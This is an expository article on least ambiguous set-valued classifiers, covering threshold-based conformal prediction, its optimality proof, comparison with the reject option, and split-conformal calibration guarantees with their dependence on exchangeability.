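# Least ambiguous set-valued classifiers: threshold-based conformal prediction and its limits under distribution shift

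## Prediction sets, coverage and ambiguity

A set-valued classifier returns a set of plausible labels for each input instead of a single label. A least ambiguous set-valued classifier returns the smallest sets, on average, that keep errors below a chosen rate. In *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*, Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016) showed that such a classifier keeps every label whose probability reaches a threshold. In practice the probabilities are estimates, and the user sets the threshold using labelled cases held out of training. The sets then contain the true label as often as the user chose, say 95% of the time, provided that new cases come from the same source as the held-out ones. If they come from a different source, the rate can fall, and the user cannot tell by how much from the old data alone.

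Handwritten digits show why a set can be more useful than a single label. A 4 whose top strokes nearly meet looks like a 9. A single-label classifier has to return one of the two, and its output doesn't show that the image was ambiguous. The set {4, 9} rules out the other eight digits and marks the image as ambiguous, so a clerk knows which two digits to compare. Lei (2016) used misclassified digits of this kind to motivate the method in a conference talk, *Set-valued Classification with Confidence*. When Sadinle and colleagues ran their classifier on 2,007 test images from US postal data, 268 of the sets contained 4. Of those, 55 also contained 9, the digit that appeared most often with 4. No set contained both 0 and 7.

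### Coverage and ambiguity

X denotes the input, Y its true label and K the number of classes, which is ten for digits. A set-valued classifier H maps each input x to a subset H(x) of the K labels, called the prediction set. For digits, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible prediction sets, from the empty set to the set of all ten labels.

Coverage is the probability that the prediction set contains the true label, P(Y ∈ H(X)). If 960 of 1,000 sets contain the digit the writer meant, the observed coverage is 96%. The error level, α, is the largest permitted probability of leaving out the true label, so the coverage target is 1 − α, or 95% for an error level of 0.05.

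A classifier can reach 100% coverage by returning all ten digits for every image, but those sets give no information about which digit is shown. The second quantity is therefore ambiguity, the expected number of labels in the prediction set, E|H(X)|. In an example from Lei's talk, 1,918 of 2,007 test digits received one label, 87 received two and 2 received three, so the ambiguity was (1,918 + 174 + 6) / 2,007, or about 1.045.

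Sadinle and colleagues minimise the expected set size, E|H(X)|, subject to the error constraint P(Y ∉ H(X)) ≤ α. Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2021) survey other trade-offs between size and error in *Set-valued classification* and argue that none is uniformly better. One alternative is to fix the size of every set. The ImageNet challenge, a contest in sorting photographs into 1,000 classes, did this by scoring each program on its five best guesses. This rule gives five labels to clear and ambiguous pictures alike, and it does not control the error rate. Another alternative is to cap the average size and minimise the error. Capping the error instead suits a user who knows how many mistakes are tolerable but not how many labels that will take.

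Coverage also depends on which cases are averaged. Total coverage, which many papers call marginal coverage, averages over all inputs and classes. Class-specific coverage, P(Y ∈ H(X) | Y = y), counts only the cases whose true label is y. Suppose 95 of every 100 patients are healthy and a classifier returns {healthy} for everyone. Its total coverage is 95%, but its coverage among the sick is zero. The framework of Sadinle and colleagues can target either kind of coverage, with a separate error level α_y for each class in the class-specific version. Input-conditional coverage is stricter still because the 95% must hold for each particular input, such as a single handwritten digit, rather than on average across digits.

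### Estimated probabilities and held-out cases

The relevant probability, p(y|x), is the chance that the label is y given the input x. It is unknown, so a classifier estimates it with p̂(y|x), and this estimate may be poor.

For the postal digits, Sadinle and colleagues estimated label probabilities with a simple method, k nearest neighbours with k = 10. It finds the ten training images closest to the new one and uses the share with each label as that label's estimated probability. If six are 4s and four are 9s, the estimates are 0.6 for 4, 0.4 for 9 and zero for every other digit. The estimates are therefore multiples of 0.1, and a zero means only that none of the ten neighbours had that label.

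Neural networks give smoother probability estimates, but not necessarily more accurate ones. Chzhen and colleagues ran a pre-trained image network, ResNet-152, on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. For each image, they added labels from the most probable downwards until the estimated probabilities summed to at least 1 − ε. If the probabilities were exact, the chance of missing the true label would be at most ε for every image. Each image has only one recorded label, so they could not check this for individual images and measured the error rate of each class instead. Error rates exceeded ε. Temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a single fitted number before converting them to probabilities, reduced the excess but did not eliminate it. Class error rates are a rough proxy, because a class that is seldom the most likely label can exceed ε even when the probabilities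 are exact. But temperature scaling changed only the probabilities, so inaccurate probabilities caused at least part of the excess.

The coverage guarantee holds even when the estimated class probabilities are inaccurate, because the threshold reflects how the classifier actually performs on labelled cases. The sets are no longer guaranteed to be the smallest possible, however, since *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification* (2025) states that result only under the assumption of accurate class probabilities. *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (2025) also points out that a poorly calibrated classifier may leave coverage uneven across different kinds of input.

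The calibration data are the labelled cases used to set the threshold. Sadinle and colleagues fitted their digit classifier on two thirds of 7,291 training images and kept the remaining third, about 2,430 images, for calibration. Each calibration case has a true-class score, which is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. If the ambiguous digit above is in fact a 4, its true-class score is 0.6. Scores on the images used to fit the classifier would be too high. With nearest neighbours, for example, each of those images would be one of its own ten neighbours.

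Calibration data are informative about a new case only if the two are related, and the usual assumption is that they are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same when the cases are reordered. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. So are marbles drawn from an urn without replacement, even though each draw changes the odds for the next, so exchangeability is a slightly weaker condition than independence. For digits, suppose a clerk shuffles 3,000 envelopes from one sorting office, calibrates on the first 2,999 and tests on the last. Because chance alone decided which envelope came last, its true-class score is as likely to be the lowest of the 3,000 as the highest.

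Exchangeability fails if the calibration envelopes are American and the test envelopes are German. Many German writers cross their 7s and give the 1 a long upstroke, so the order of the cases carries information. This kind of difference is called distribution shift, and it can affect the inputs, the class frequencies or the relation between input and label. A weak classifier makes the prediction sets larger but does not break exchangeability.

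### Multi-label classification and the reject option

Readers often confuse set-valued classification with multi-label classification because both return sets. Chzhen and colleagues distinguish them by their data. In multi-label classification, one case can have several labels, such as the categories of a Wikipedia article, and the training set lists them all. In set-valued classification, each case has exactly one label, so the set {4, 9} means that the label is either 4 or 9. The class probabilities therefore sum to one in set-valued classification but can sum to more in multi-label classification.

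Some images show several objects but have only one recorded label. ImageNet, for example, contains a photograph of a banana, an orange and a green apple whose official label is "banana". Coverage depends only on the recorded label, so a prediction set containing only "orange" and "apple" counts as an error, even though both fruits are in the picture.

Classification with a reject option is more closely related to set-valued classification. The classifier may decline to answer, usually so that a person can decide instead. The idea goes back to C. K. Chow, whose 1970 paper gave the optimal rule. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a rejection a loss of ρ and a right answer a loss of 0, then answering with the most probable label has an expected loss of one minus that label's probability. The best policy is therefore to answer when the highest probability is at least 1 − ρ and to reject otherwise.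 With ρ = 0.1, the threshold is 0.9, so the digit with estimates of 0.6 and 0.4 goes to the clerk.

Sadinle and colleagues treat a rejection as the set of all K labels, which makes the reject option a special case of set-valued classification that allows only sets of size 1 and size K. With a reject option, the clerk who receives the doubtful digit no longer learns that it is a 4 or a 9. To measure this loss, they tuned a reject-option classifier to the same 98% coverage as their own on the postal digits. Its ambiguity was 2.09, against 1.27 for theirs. Every rejection counts as ten labels, so the reject-option classifier rejected about 12% of the images. (Their 1.27 is well above the 1.045 in Lei's talk, though both analyses started from ten nearest neighbours and a 95% target for each class.) On measurements of abalone, a shellfish, sorted into three age groups, the gap at 90% coverage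 was narrower, 2.02 against 1.78, as expected when a rejection counts as only three labels.

Ambiguity favours sets over rejections by construction. A sorting office that hands every unsettled envelope to a clerk may care more about the number of these envelopes than about the number of candidates for each.

A list of candidate labels does not express novelty well. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, where the model cannot recover the right label in some region of inputs, from novelty rejection, where the input is unlike anything in the training data. More training data may not resolve ambiguity, for instance when two classes overlap. As an example of novelty, a digit classifier given the letter Q still spreads its whole probability over ten labels, all of them wrong, because class probabilities must sum to one.

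### Origins and names

Set-valued classification grew partly out of the reject option. Ha (1997), in *The optimum class-selective rejection rule*, proposed assigning a doubtful pattern to the subset of classes most likely to have produced it, and scored a rule by a weighted sum of its error rate and its average number of classes. The best rule under that score is again a threshold on class probabilities, equal to the penalty for each extra label. However, the user has to choose the penalty, and it is hard to predict how many errors a given penalty will produce.

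The guarantee comes from conformal prediction, which began with *Learning by Transduction* (Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik, 1998). They used support-vector machines, classifiers whose boundary depends on a usually small share of the training points, the support vectors. To classify a new digit as 2 or 7, their procedure tries both labels and refits the machine each time. Suppose the digit becomes a support vector when labelled 7 but not when labelled 2, and only 5% of the points are support vectors in the first case. Either the label 7 is wrong or something with a probability of 5% has happened, so the procedure returns 2 with 95% confidence. In a test on 100 postal digits, it made five errors and left one case undecided, while an ordinary support-vector machine made one error. They concluded that optimising confidence and optimising accuracy are partly different tasks. Their procedure still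 returned one label with a confidence, but *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer, 2005) set out conformal prediction as a general theory, in which the output can be a set with guaranteed coverage.

*Classification with confidence* (Lei, 2014) introduced the question of prediction set size for two classes. Its classifier consists of two regions of the input space, each of which must cover its own class with a specified probability. Inputs in the overlap are ambiguous, so the aim is to minimize the probability of the overlap. *Learning Confidence Sets using Support Vector Machines* (Wang and Qiao, 2018) later learned such regions directly, without first estimating class probabilities. Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman extended the problem to any number of classes and dropped Lei's requirement that the regions together cover every possible input. This gave a simpler solution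 but allowed empty sets. The journal version of their paper appeared in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* in 2019.

Sadinle and colleagues called their classifiers LABEL, for "least ambiguous with bounded error levels". Later papers mostly use other names. *Localized Conformal Prediction for Image Classification with Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses LAC, for "least ambiguous set-valued classifier", and *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) credits them with a single entry, "LAC / THR", where THR is short for threshold. These papers also apply the cut-off to a score, 1 − p̂(y|x), rather than to the estimated probability itself. They keep the labels whose score is at most q, which is the same as keeping those with an estimated probability of at least 1 − q. The only substantive difference in usage is that LABEL also covered a version with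 a separate threshold for each class, whereas LAC and THR normally mean a single threshold for all classes.

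## Why a threshold on class probabilities gives the smallest sets

Suppose the user knows how often each input x occurs and the true probability p(y|x) of every label. The task is then to find, without using any data, the rule H that minimises the ambiguity E|H(X)| subject to P(Y ∉ H(X)) ≤ α. Even with only three inputs and three labels, there are 8³ = 512 possible rules, because each input can receive any of eight label sets.

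Sadinle and colleagues solved this problem in their Theorem 1. Consider p(Y|X), the probability that the true label of a random case had, given its input. Let t_α be its α quantile, so that a share α of cases have a true label less probable than t_α. Provided that no positive share of cases sits exactly at t_α, the optimal classifier is

H*(x) = {y : p(y|x) ≥ t_α}.

The same threshold t_α applies to every input and every label. The set contains the true label exactly when p(Y|X) ≥ t_α, and t_α is chosen so that this happens with probability 1 − α, which is the required coverage. By the theorem, no other rule with this coverage has smaller sets on average.

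### An example with three inputs

Three inputs are equally likely, and their labels have these probabilities:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Input 2 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Input 3 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

As the threshold falls, labels join the sets one at a time:

| Threshold | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Total coverage | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
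| 0.90 | {a} | ∅ | ∅ | 0.300 | 0.33 |
| 0.60 | {a} | {a} | ∅ | 0.500 | 0.67 |
| 0.40 | {a} | {a} | {a} | 0.633 | 1.00 |
| 0.35 | {a} | {a} | {a, b} | 0.750 | 1.33 |
| 0.30 | {a} | {a, b} | {a, b} | 0.850 | 1.67 |
| 0.25 | {a} | {a, b} | {a, b, c} | 0.933 | 2.00 |
| 0.10 | {a} | {a, b, c} | {a, b, c} | 0.967 | 2.33 |
| 0.08 | {a, b} | {a, b, c} | {a, b, c} | 0.993 | 2.67 |
| 0.02 | {a, b, c} | {a, b, c} | {a, b, c} | 1.000 | 3.00 |

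At a threshold of 0.30, the three sets hold five labels in all, so the ambiguity is 5/3, or 1.67. The sets contain the true label with probabilities 0.90, 0.90 and 0.75, so the coverage is their average, 0.85. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 adds label c to the set for input 3, which raises coverage to 0.933 and ambiguity to 2.

A rule that gives every input its two most probable labels also has an ambiguity of 2, but its coverage is only (0.98 + 0.90 + 0.75) / 3, or 0.877. It includes b for input 1, where b has a probability of 0.08, and leaves out c for input 3, where c has a probability of 0.25. Chzhen and colleagues found that thresholding also made fewer errors than fixed-size sets of the same average size on handwritten digits, ImageNet and PlantCLEF2015, a collection of plant photographs. The gap varied between datasets.

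### The proof

A set-valued classifier amounts to a list of input–label pairs, with (x, y) on the list whenever H(x) contains y. Adding a pair to the list has two effects:

- The set for x grows by one label. Since x occurs with probability p(x), the ambiguity rises by p(x).
- The set now contains the true label whenever the input is x and the label is y. The coverage rises by the probability of that combination, p(x, y).

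Ambiguity is the sum of p(x) over the pairs in H, and coverage is the sum of p(x, y) over the same pairs. (For continuous inputs, integrals replace the sums.) Each pair therefore adds p(x, y) / p(x) = p(y|x) of coverage per unit of ambiguity. The frequency of the input cancels out because it scales coverage and ambiguity equally. Adding pairs from highest to lowest p(y|x) until coverage reaches 1 − α gives a threshold rule.

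Taking the best pairs first is plausible, but it is not yet a proof, because some other combination of pairs might do better. To rule this out, let H* be the threshold rule with threshold t > 0 and coverage 1 − α, and let H be any rule with at least that coverage. The difference p(x, y) − t·p(x) is zero or positive for every pair in H* and negative for every pair outside it. No rule can have a larger sum of these differences than H*, so

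coverage(H*) − t · ambiguity(H*) ≥ coverage(H) − t · ambiguity(H).

Since H has at least as much coverage as H*, the inequality implies that H also has at least as much ambiguity, which completes the proof.

The inequality also lets us interpret the threshold t as the penalty for including a label. H* is the best rule for a user who assigns that penalty to each label and a penalty of 1 to each error, which is the penalised problem that Ha studied in 1997. At a threshold of 0.30, a label is worth including if it raises the coverage for that input by at least 0.30. No rule with the same ambiguity as H* has higher coverage, so a user who caps the average size and minimises the error gets the same family of rules, as Chzhen and colleagues note in their survey. The two users differ only in how they find the threshold.

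### The Neyman–Pearson lemma and ties

Sadinle and colleagues derived Theorem 1 from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about hypothesis tests. A test's power is the probability that it rejects a hypothesis when a stated alternative is true. The lemma identifies the most powerful test among those with the same probability of rejecting a true hypothesis. That test rejects the hypothesis for the outcomes that are least likely under the hypothesis relative to the alternative.

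Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues (2016) spelled out the correspondence in *Criteria of efficiency for conformal prediction*. Under the hypothesis, the pair (x, y) comes from the true distribution. Under the alternative, x still comes from the true distribution, but y is drawn uniformly from all K labels. Leaving y out of the set for x corresponds to rejecting the hypothesis for that pair, so a false rejection is a missed true label. The power is the probability that the set excludes a random label, 1 − E|H(X)|/K, so maximising power minimises ambiguity. In the example, a threshold of 0.30 keeps five of nine equally likely pairs, so the power is 4/9 and the ambiguity is 3 × 5/9, or 1.67 again.

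The correspondence also holds for measures of size other than the number of labels. In the general version given by *Fuzzy Prediction Sets* (2025), a prediction set has the smallest expected size exactly when its matching test is most powerful against an alternative built from the chosen measure of size. In his talk, Lei instead interpreted the set as the labels that are not rejected when each label has its own test. This reading leads naturally to a separate threshold for each class.

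Ties at the threshold need separate treatment. In the example, no threshold gives exactly 90% coverage, because coverage jumps from 0.85 to 0.933 when c joins the set for input 3. Theorem 1 assumes there are no such jumps. If the inputs are continuous, Sadinle and colleagues keep only as many of the pairs at the threshold as the target requires. If the inputs are discrete, the classifier may have to randomise. Including c for input 3 with probability 0.6 brings coverage to exactly 0.90 and ambiguity to 1.87. *Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints* (2025) points out that randomising also simplifies the mathematics, because error and size both become linear in the inclusion probabilities.

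Without randomisation, taking input-label pairs in order of p(y|x) can miss the best rule. Suppose a rule is 0.05 short of its coverage target. The next pair in order has an input frequency of 0.4 and a label probability of 0.25, so it adds 0.10 to coverage and 0.4 to ambiguity. A pair further down the order has an input frequency of 0.25 and a label probability of 0.20, so it adds the missing 0.05 to coverage and only 0.25 to ambiguity. Finding the best rule then means searching through combinations, which is why Vovk and colleagues considered only randomised predictors. A user who doesn't want sets to vary by chance can include every label at the threshold. The coverage will be slightly higher than necessary, but by the proof above no rule with that much coverage has smaller sets.

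### Other measures of size

Theorem 1 had close precursors in conformal prediction. Vovk, Petej and Fedorova proved the version with a separate error limit for each class in *From conformal to probabilistic prediction* (2018, first published in 2014). For a finite number of inputs, Vovk and colleagues (2016) proved the version for total coverage and also a converse: any score that gives the smallest sets at every error level must rank pairs in the same order as p(y|x), except among pairs with equal probability.

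The 2016 paper then considered the same question for ten measures of efficiency. Five apply at one chosen error level. Each of these has a counterpart with the same optimal rule that uses p-values to cover all error levels at once. A label's p-value is the error level at which the label drops out of the set.

| Quantity to minimise | Counterpart over all error levels | Which labels the best rule drops first |
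|---|---|---|
| Number of labels | Sum of p-values | Those with the lowest p(y\|x) |
| Number of false labels | Sum of p-values of false labels | Those with the lowest p(y\|x) |
| Labels beyond the first | Sum of p-values except the largest | Those with the lowest p(y\|x), but each input's top label only after all the others |
| Share of sets with several labels | Second-largest p-value | All but the top label, starting with the inputs whose top label is most probable |
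| Share of sets with a false label | Largest p-value of a false label | The same, but only for inputs with a label above 1/2 |

Minimizing the average number of labels in a set gives the same rule as minimizing the average number of false labels, because the two averages differ only by the coverage, which the user has fixed. At a threshold of 0.30, for example, sets contain 1.67 labels on average, of which 0.85 are true and 0.82 are false.

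The best rule is different when the user wants as few sets as possible with more than one label. Adding a third label to a set that already has two doesn't change that count, so the best rule returns either the top label alone or every label. At error levels so high that single labels already suffice, it returns single labels and empty sets. In the example, such a rule could return {a}, {a} and {a, b, c}. Compared with the threshold rule at 0.30, it has the same ambiguity (1.67) and slightly lower coverage (0.833 against 0.85), but it gives more than one label to only one of the three inputs instead of two.

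Vovk and colleagues give an even simpler case, a single input with label probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 and an error level of 20%. The threshold rule always returns the two most probable labels. An alternative rule returns all three labels 60% of the time and only the most probable one 40% of the time. Both have 80% coverage. The alternative has a higher ambiguity, 2.2 against 2, but it returns a single label 40% of the time, which the threshold rule never does.

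With two classes, the only set with several labels is the one containing both, and a threshold on p(y|x) is optimal for all ten measures if ties are broken suitably. With more classes, the user has to choose among the measures. Vovk and colleagues prefer those that reward ranking by p(y|x). They object that the others encourage a predictor to ignore large differences between the less probable labels, and that the best rule may depend on an arbitrary choice when two labels tie as the most probable. They concede that some of these other measures may turn out to be useful.

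Wang, Sun and Dobriban (2025), in *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction*, argue instead that a single label is usually the most useful output, because a set of two or more may require a person to step in. Their method minimises the share of sets with several labels plus λ times the average set size. A very large λ gives LAC, λ = 0 gives sets containing either the top label or all labels, and values in between give a compromise. Wang et al. compared the three at 95% coverage, using estimated probabilities. Each cell below shows the average number of labels and the share of sets with more than one.

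| Task | LAC | Top label or all | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 (1,000 labels) | 2.27; 46.6% | 249; 24.9% | 2.48; 37.0% |
| ImageNet, ViT-h-14 (1,000 labels) | 1.29; 22.4% | 136; 13.5% | 1.36; 17.5% |
| Kidney cell images (8 labels) | 2.65; 78.8% | 4.93; 56.2% | 2.85; 63.8% |
| Multiple-choice questions (4 labels) | 2.43; 67.5% | 2.63; 54.4% | 2.48; 58.7% |

LAC had the smallest sets throughout, as the theorem implies for exact probabilities, but it also had the largest share of sets with several labels. The "top label or all" rule adds only 0.2 labels per question with four options, but about 247 per image with a thousand classes. The compromise looks attractive on ImageNet, where with ResNet-152 it removed a fifth of the sets with several labels while adding 0.2 labels per image.

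### The comparison with the reject option

The "top label or all" rule is the same as Chow's reject option. Sadinle and colleagues compared it with LAC by ambiguity, which LAC is designed to minimise, so their experiments are mainly useful for measuring the size of the difference.

The abalone data cover 4,177 animals, which Sadinle and colleagues grouped as young (up to 8 years), middle (9 or 10) and old (11 or more). They used a penalised logistic regression to estimate the probability of each group from eight features such as sex, length and weight, and tested on a fifth of the animals. For a coverage target of 90%, LAC's threshold was 0.217, while the reject option had to reject whenever no group reached a probability of 0.6. The reject option had an ambiguity of 2.02, against 1.78 for LAC, which implies that it rejected about 51% of the animals. Its ambiguity was higher because young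 animals resemble middle ones and middle ones resemble old ones. LAC can list two groups in such cases, but a rejection always lists all three.

The synthetic data consisted of 2,000 simulated points in the plane from three classes. At 98% coverage, the ambiguity was 1.083 for LAC and 1.164 for the reject option. The classes were easy to separate, so most points received one label under either method. The reject option rejected 8.2% of the points, giving each of them all three labels. LAC returned no empty sets, so it gave several labels to at most 8.3% of the points. The two methods may therefore have given several labels to nearly the same number of points, with LAC's ambiguity lower because it gave those points two labels instead of three.

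These are single datasets, but Sadinle and colleagues also ran repeated simulations at a 95% target. In three settings with three classes each, LAC averaged 1.21, 1.51 and 1.41 labels, against 1.28, 1.94 and 1.78 for the reject option. In a setting with five classes modelled on the abalone data, LAC averaged 1.87 labels and the reject option 3.64. LAC had lower ambiguity in all 1,000 runs of each setting. In the five-class setting, however, its coverage was only 69% and 53% for two of the rarer classes, which a target for total coverage allows.

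### How far the premises hold

Ambiguity counts every label equally, but in practice some labels take more effort to follow up than others. If including label y adds effort w_y, the proof still works with w_y·p(x) in place of p(x), and the best rule keeps the labels for which p(y|x)/w_y reaches a threshold. Suppose that in the example b takes twice as much effort to check as a or c. The ratios for input 3 become 0.40, 0.175 and 0.25, so c joins the set before b as the threshold falls, even though b is more probable.

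The loss from a set may also differ from the sum of the losses from its labels. Adding a second disease to a set doesn't make the doctor's decision harder if both diseases call for the same drug, but it does if they call for opposite treatments. A threshold on single labels can't account for this. *Utility-Directed Conformal Prediction* (2024) therefore replaces the number of labels with any loss function on whole sets, and aims for a low loss at the same coverage. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) considers a decision maker who sees only the set and wants protection against the worst label in it. This decision maker needs sets that maximize the guaranteed utility, and small sets help only to the extent that they rule out labels that would change the decision.

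The constraint in Theorem 1 is also an average. At a threshold of 0.30, coverage is 0.90 for inputs 1 and 2 but only 0.75 for input 3, and the average meets an 85% target. A user who wants at least 85% coverage for each input has to return all three labels for input 3, which raises the ambiguity from 1.67 to 2.

A user may instead want macro-coverage, which averages coverage over classes rather than cases, so that a rare class counts as much as a common one. Including (x, y) then adds p(x, y)/p(y) to the coverage, up to a constant factor, and *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) shows that the best rule is a threshold on p(y|x)/p(y). This rule can rank the pairs very differently. In the example, a has an overall frequency of 0.63 and c only 0.12, so c for input 3 moves from sixth place to first. *Conformal prediction with macro-coverage guarantees* (Bhattacharyya,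 Ding and Barber, 2026) extends the result to weighted averages over arbitrary groups of classes.

The least realistic premise is that the user knows the probabilities. LAC requires only the correct ranking of the pairs. If a classifier reported the square of every probability, the threshold would change but the sets would not. Errors that differ between inputs do more harm because they can change the ranking. Suppose a classifier is overconfident about input 3 and estimates 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 instead of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The label c for input 3 then falls from sixth place to eighth. To reach 90% coverage, the user now has to include c for input 2 and b for input 1 instead, which gives a coverage of 0.91 and an ambiguity of 2.33, whereas the true probabilities gave a coverage of 0.933 with an ambiguity of 2.

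When the class probabilities are estimated, a different score can do better. Vovk and colleagues tested several scores based on nearest neighbours on the US postal digits. When they measured efficiency by the p-values of the false labels, the share of neighbours with a given label, which estimates p(y|x), beat a score designed for the "top label or all" rule, as the theory predicts. They set aside very small numbers of neighbours, for which the estimates are unreliable. The best score overall was the distance to the nearest digits with other labels divided by the distance to the nearest digits with the same label, which is not an estimate of a probability.

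## Setting the threshold from held-out data and what is guaranteed

If the label probabilities are known, keeping every label whose probability reaches the α quantile of p(Y|X) gives the smallest sets. A user who has only estimates p̂(y|x) can apply the same rule, but has to find the threshold from data. Sadinle and colleagues find it with split conformal prediction, which Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2002. This procedure guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α for any classifier and any number of calibration cases, provided that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable.

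### The procedure

1. Divide the labelled data into a training part and a calibration part of n cases.
2. Fit the classifier on the training part only.
3. Compute the true-class score p̂(Yᵢ|Xᵢ) of each calibration case and sort the n scores from lowest to highest.
4. Let k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋, which is α(n + 1) rounded down to a whole number. The threshold t̂ is the k-th smallest score.
5. For a new input x, return every label with p̂(y|x) ≥ t̂.

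With 19 calibration cases and an error level of 0.1, k = ⌊0.1 × 20⌋ = 2, so the threshold is the second-smallest score. If the sorted scores begin 0.08, 0.21, 0.34, the threshold is 0.21. A new digit with estimates of 0.55 for 4, 0.35 for 9 and 0.10 for 7 receives the set {4, 9}.

If α(n + 1) is below 1, then k is zero and the classifier has to return every label. This happens with fewer than 9 calibration cases at an error level of 0.1, and with fewer than 99 at 0.01. Sadinle and colleagues' formula for t̂ does not handle this situation, because it uses the lowest score as the threshold. With five calibration cases and an error level of 0.1, that threshold would give a coverage of only 5/6, or 83%.

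Papers that use the nonconformity score 1 − p̂(y|x) take an upper quantile instead of a lower one. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) sets the threshold q̂ to the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest nonconformity score among the calibration cases, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Because ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ equals n + 1 − k, q̂ is the k-th largest nonconformity score. It belongs to the case with the k-th smallest true-class score, t̂, so q̂ = 1 − t̂. In the example, q̂ is the 18th smallest of 19 scores, or 0.79.

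The "+ 1" in the formula accounts for the new case. A simpler plug-in rule uses the highest threshold that covers a share 1 − α of the calibration cases. With 20 calibration cases and α = 0.1, the plug-in threshold is the third-smallest score, because 18 of the 20 cases reach it, but its coverage on a new case is only 18/21, or 85.7%. The split-conformal threshold is the second-smallest score, with a coverage of 19/21, or 90.5%. The difference shrinks as the calibration sample grows, and with 1,000 cases the plug-in rule's coverage is 89.9%.

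The calibration cases must not influence the classifier, even indirectly. A user who compares two networks on the calibration data, keeps the better one and then calibrates it on the same data loses the guarantee, because that network's better performance may be partly specific to those cases. The example page *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels, Sadinle et al. (2019)* from MAPIE, a Python library for conformal prediction, fits a classifier to 1,500 simulated points and calibrates it on the same 1,500. This does little harm because the classifier estimates only a mean and a variance per class and coordinate, so it can hardly overfit. With a neural network that had memorised its training data, the threshold would be far too high for new cases.

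### The rank argument

The classifier is fixed before calibration, so the same function produces the true-class scores of the n calibration cases and the new case. We assume for now that these n + 1 scores are all different.

1. The set leaves out the true label exactly when the new case's true-class score lies below t̂, the k-th smallest calibration score.
2. This happens exactly when the new score ranks among the k lowest of all n + 1 scores.
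3. **Because the n + 1 cases are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to have each of the n + 1 ranks.**
4. The probability of an error is therefore k/(n + 1), which is at most α because k is at most α(n + 1).

With 19 calibration cases and α = 0.1, the set misses the true label only if the new score ranks first or second of 20, which has a probability of 2/20, or 10%.

Only step 3 uses exchangeability, since the other steps are arithmetic and hold for any data. If the new case comes from a different source, its score may fall among the k lowest far more often than k times in n + 1, and the rest of the proof does not limit how often this happens.

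Step 3 also places almost no restrictions on the training data. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) shows that the calibration cases and the new case need only be exchangeable conditional on the training data. A classifier trained on American envelopes therefore keeps its guarantee on German ones, provided the calibration envelopes are German too. It will probably return larger sets than a classifier trained on German handwriting.

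Without ties, the same argument gives an upper bound. Coverage is exactly 1 − k/(n + 1), and rounding α(n + 1) down to k changes it by less than one rank, so

1 − α ≤ P(Y ∈ H(X)) < 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

With 25 calibration cases and α = 0.1, k is 2 and the coverage is 24/26, or 92.3%, which is below the upper bound of 93.8%. With 1,000 cases, coverage lies between 90% and 90.1%, so it barely exceeds the target, although the sets may still be large.

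When scores tie, the lower bound still holds but the upper one can fail, because the set includes every label that scores exactly t̂. A classifier that gave each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1 would have a threshold of 0.1 and always return all ten digits, with 100% coverage. Ten nearest neighbours produces less extreme ties, since every estimate is a multiple of 0.1. Suppose 8% of digits have a true-class score below 0.5 and another 6% score exactly 0.5. With a large calibration sample and α = 0.1, the threshold is 0.5 and coverage is 92%. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore add to the upper bound the probability that the new score equals one of the others. Breaking ties at random restores the original bound, but according to Angelopoulos and Bates, users rarely do this.

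### Coverage for one calibration sample

The coverage guarantee is an average over both calibration samples and new cases, but a user draws one calibration sample and applies its threshold to every later case. If that sample happens to contain too few difficult cases, the threshold will be too high, and coverage will stay below the target as long as that threshold is used.

Errors therefore tend to cluster. With 19 calibration cases, the probability of an error, meaning that the set for a new case misses the true label, is 2/20. After one error, the probability of an error on the next case rises to 3/21, or 14%, because the first error is evidence that the threshold is too high.

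For independent draws without ties, the coverage that one calibration sample produces in the long run follows a Beta distribution, a standard family of distributions on the numbers between 0 and 1. To see why, replace each true-class score by the share of all cases that score lower. These shares are uniform between 0 and 1, however good or bad the classifier is. The error rate for a given calibration sample is the share of cases that score below t̂, so it is the k-th smallest of n uniform numbers, which follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. Coverage is one minus the error rate and follows

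Beta(n + 1 − k, k).

The mean of this distribution is 1 − k/(n + 1), the coverage from the rank argument. As *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out, the standard guarantee controls only this mean, while the lower tail gives the frequency of unlucky calibration samples. At an error level of 0.1, the distribution narrows as follows:

| Calibration cases | k | Mean coverage | Standard deviation | Chance of coverage below 85% |
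|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 2 | 0.900 | 0.065 | 20% |
| 100 | 10 | 0.901 | 0.030 | 5.5% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.900 | 0.0095 | under 0.001% |

With 1,000 cases, about 96% of calibration samples give a coverage between 0.88 and 0.92, according to *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024). Angelopoulos and Bates likewise consider about 1,000 cases enough for most purposes. Higher precision is expensive. Marques (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, computed how many calibration cases a user needs for coverage to lie within a given distance of the target with 95% probability:

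| Coverage target | Within 5 points | Within 1 point | Within 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 241 | 6,142 | 24,581 |
| 90% | 128 | 3,448 | 13,821 |
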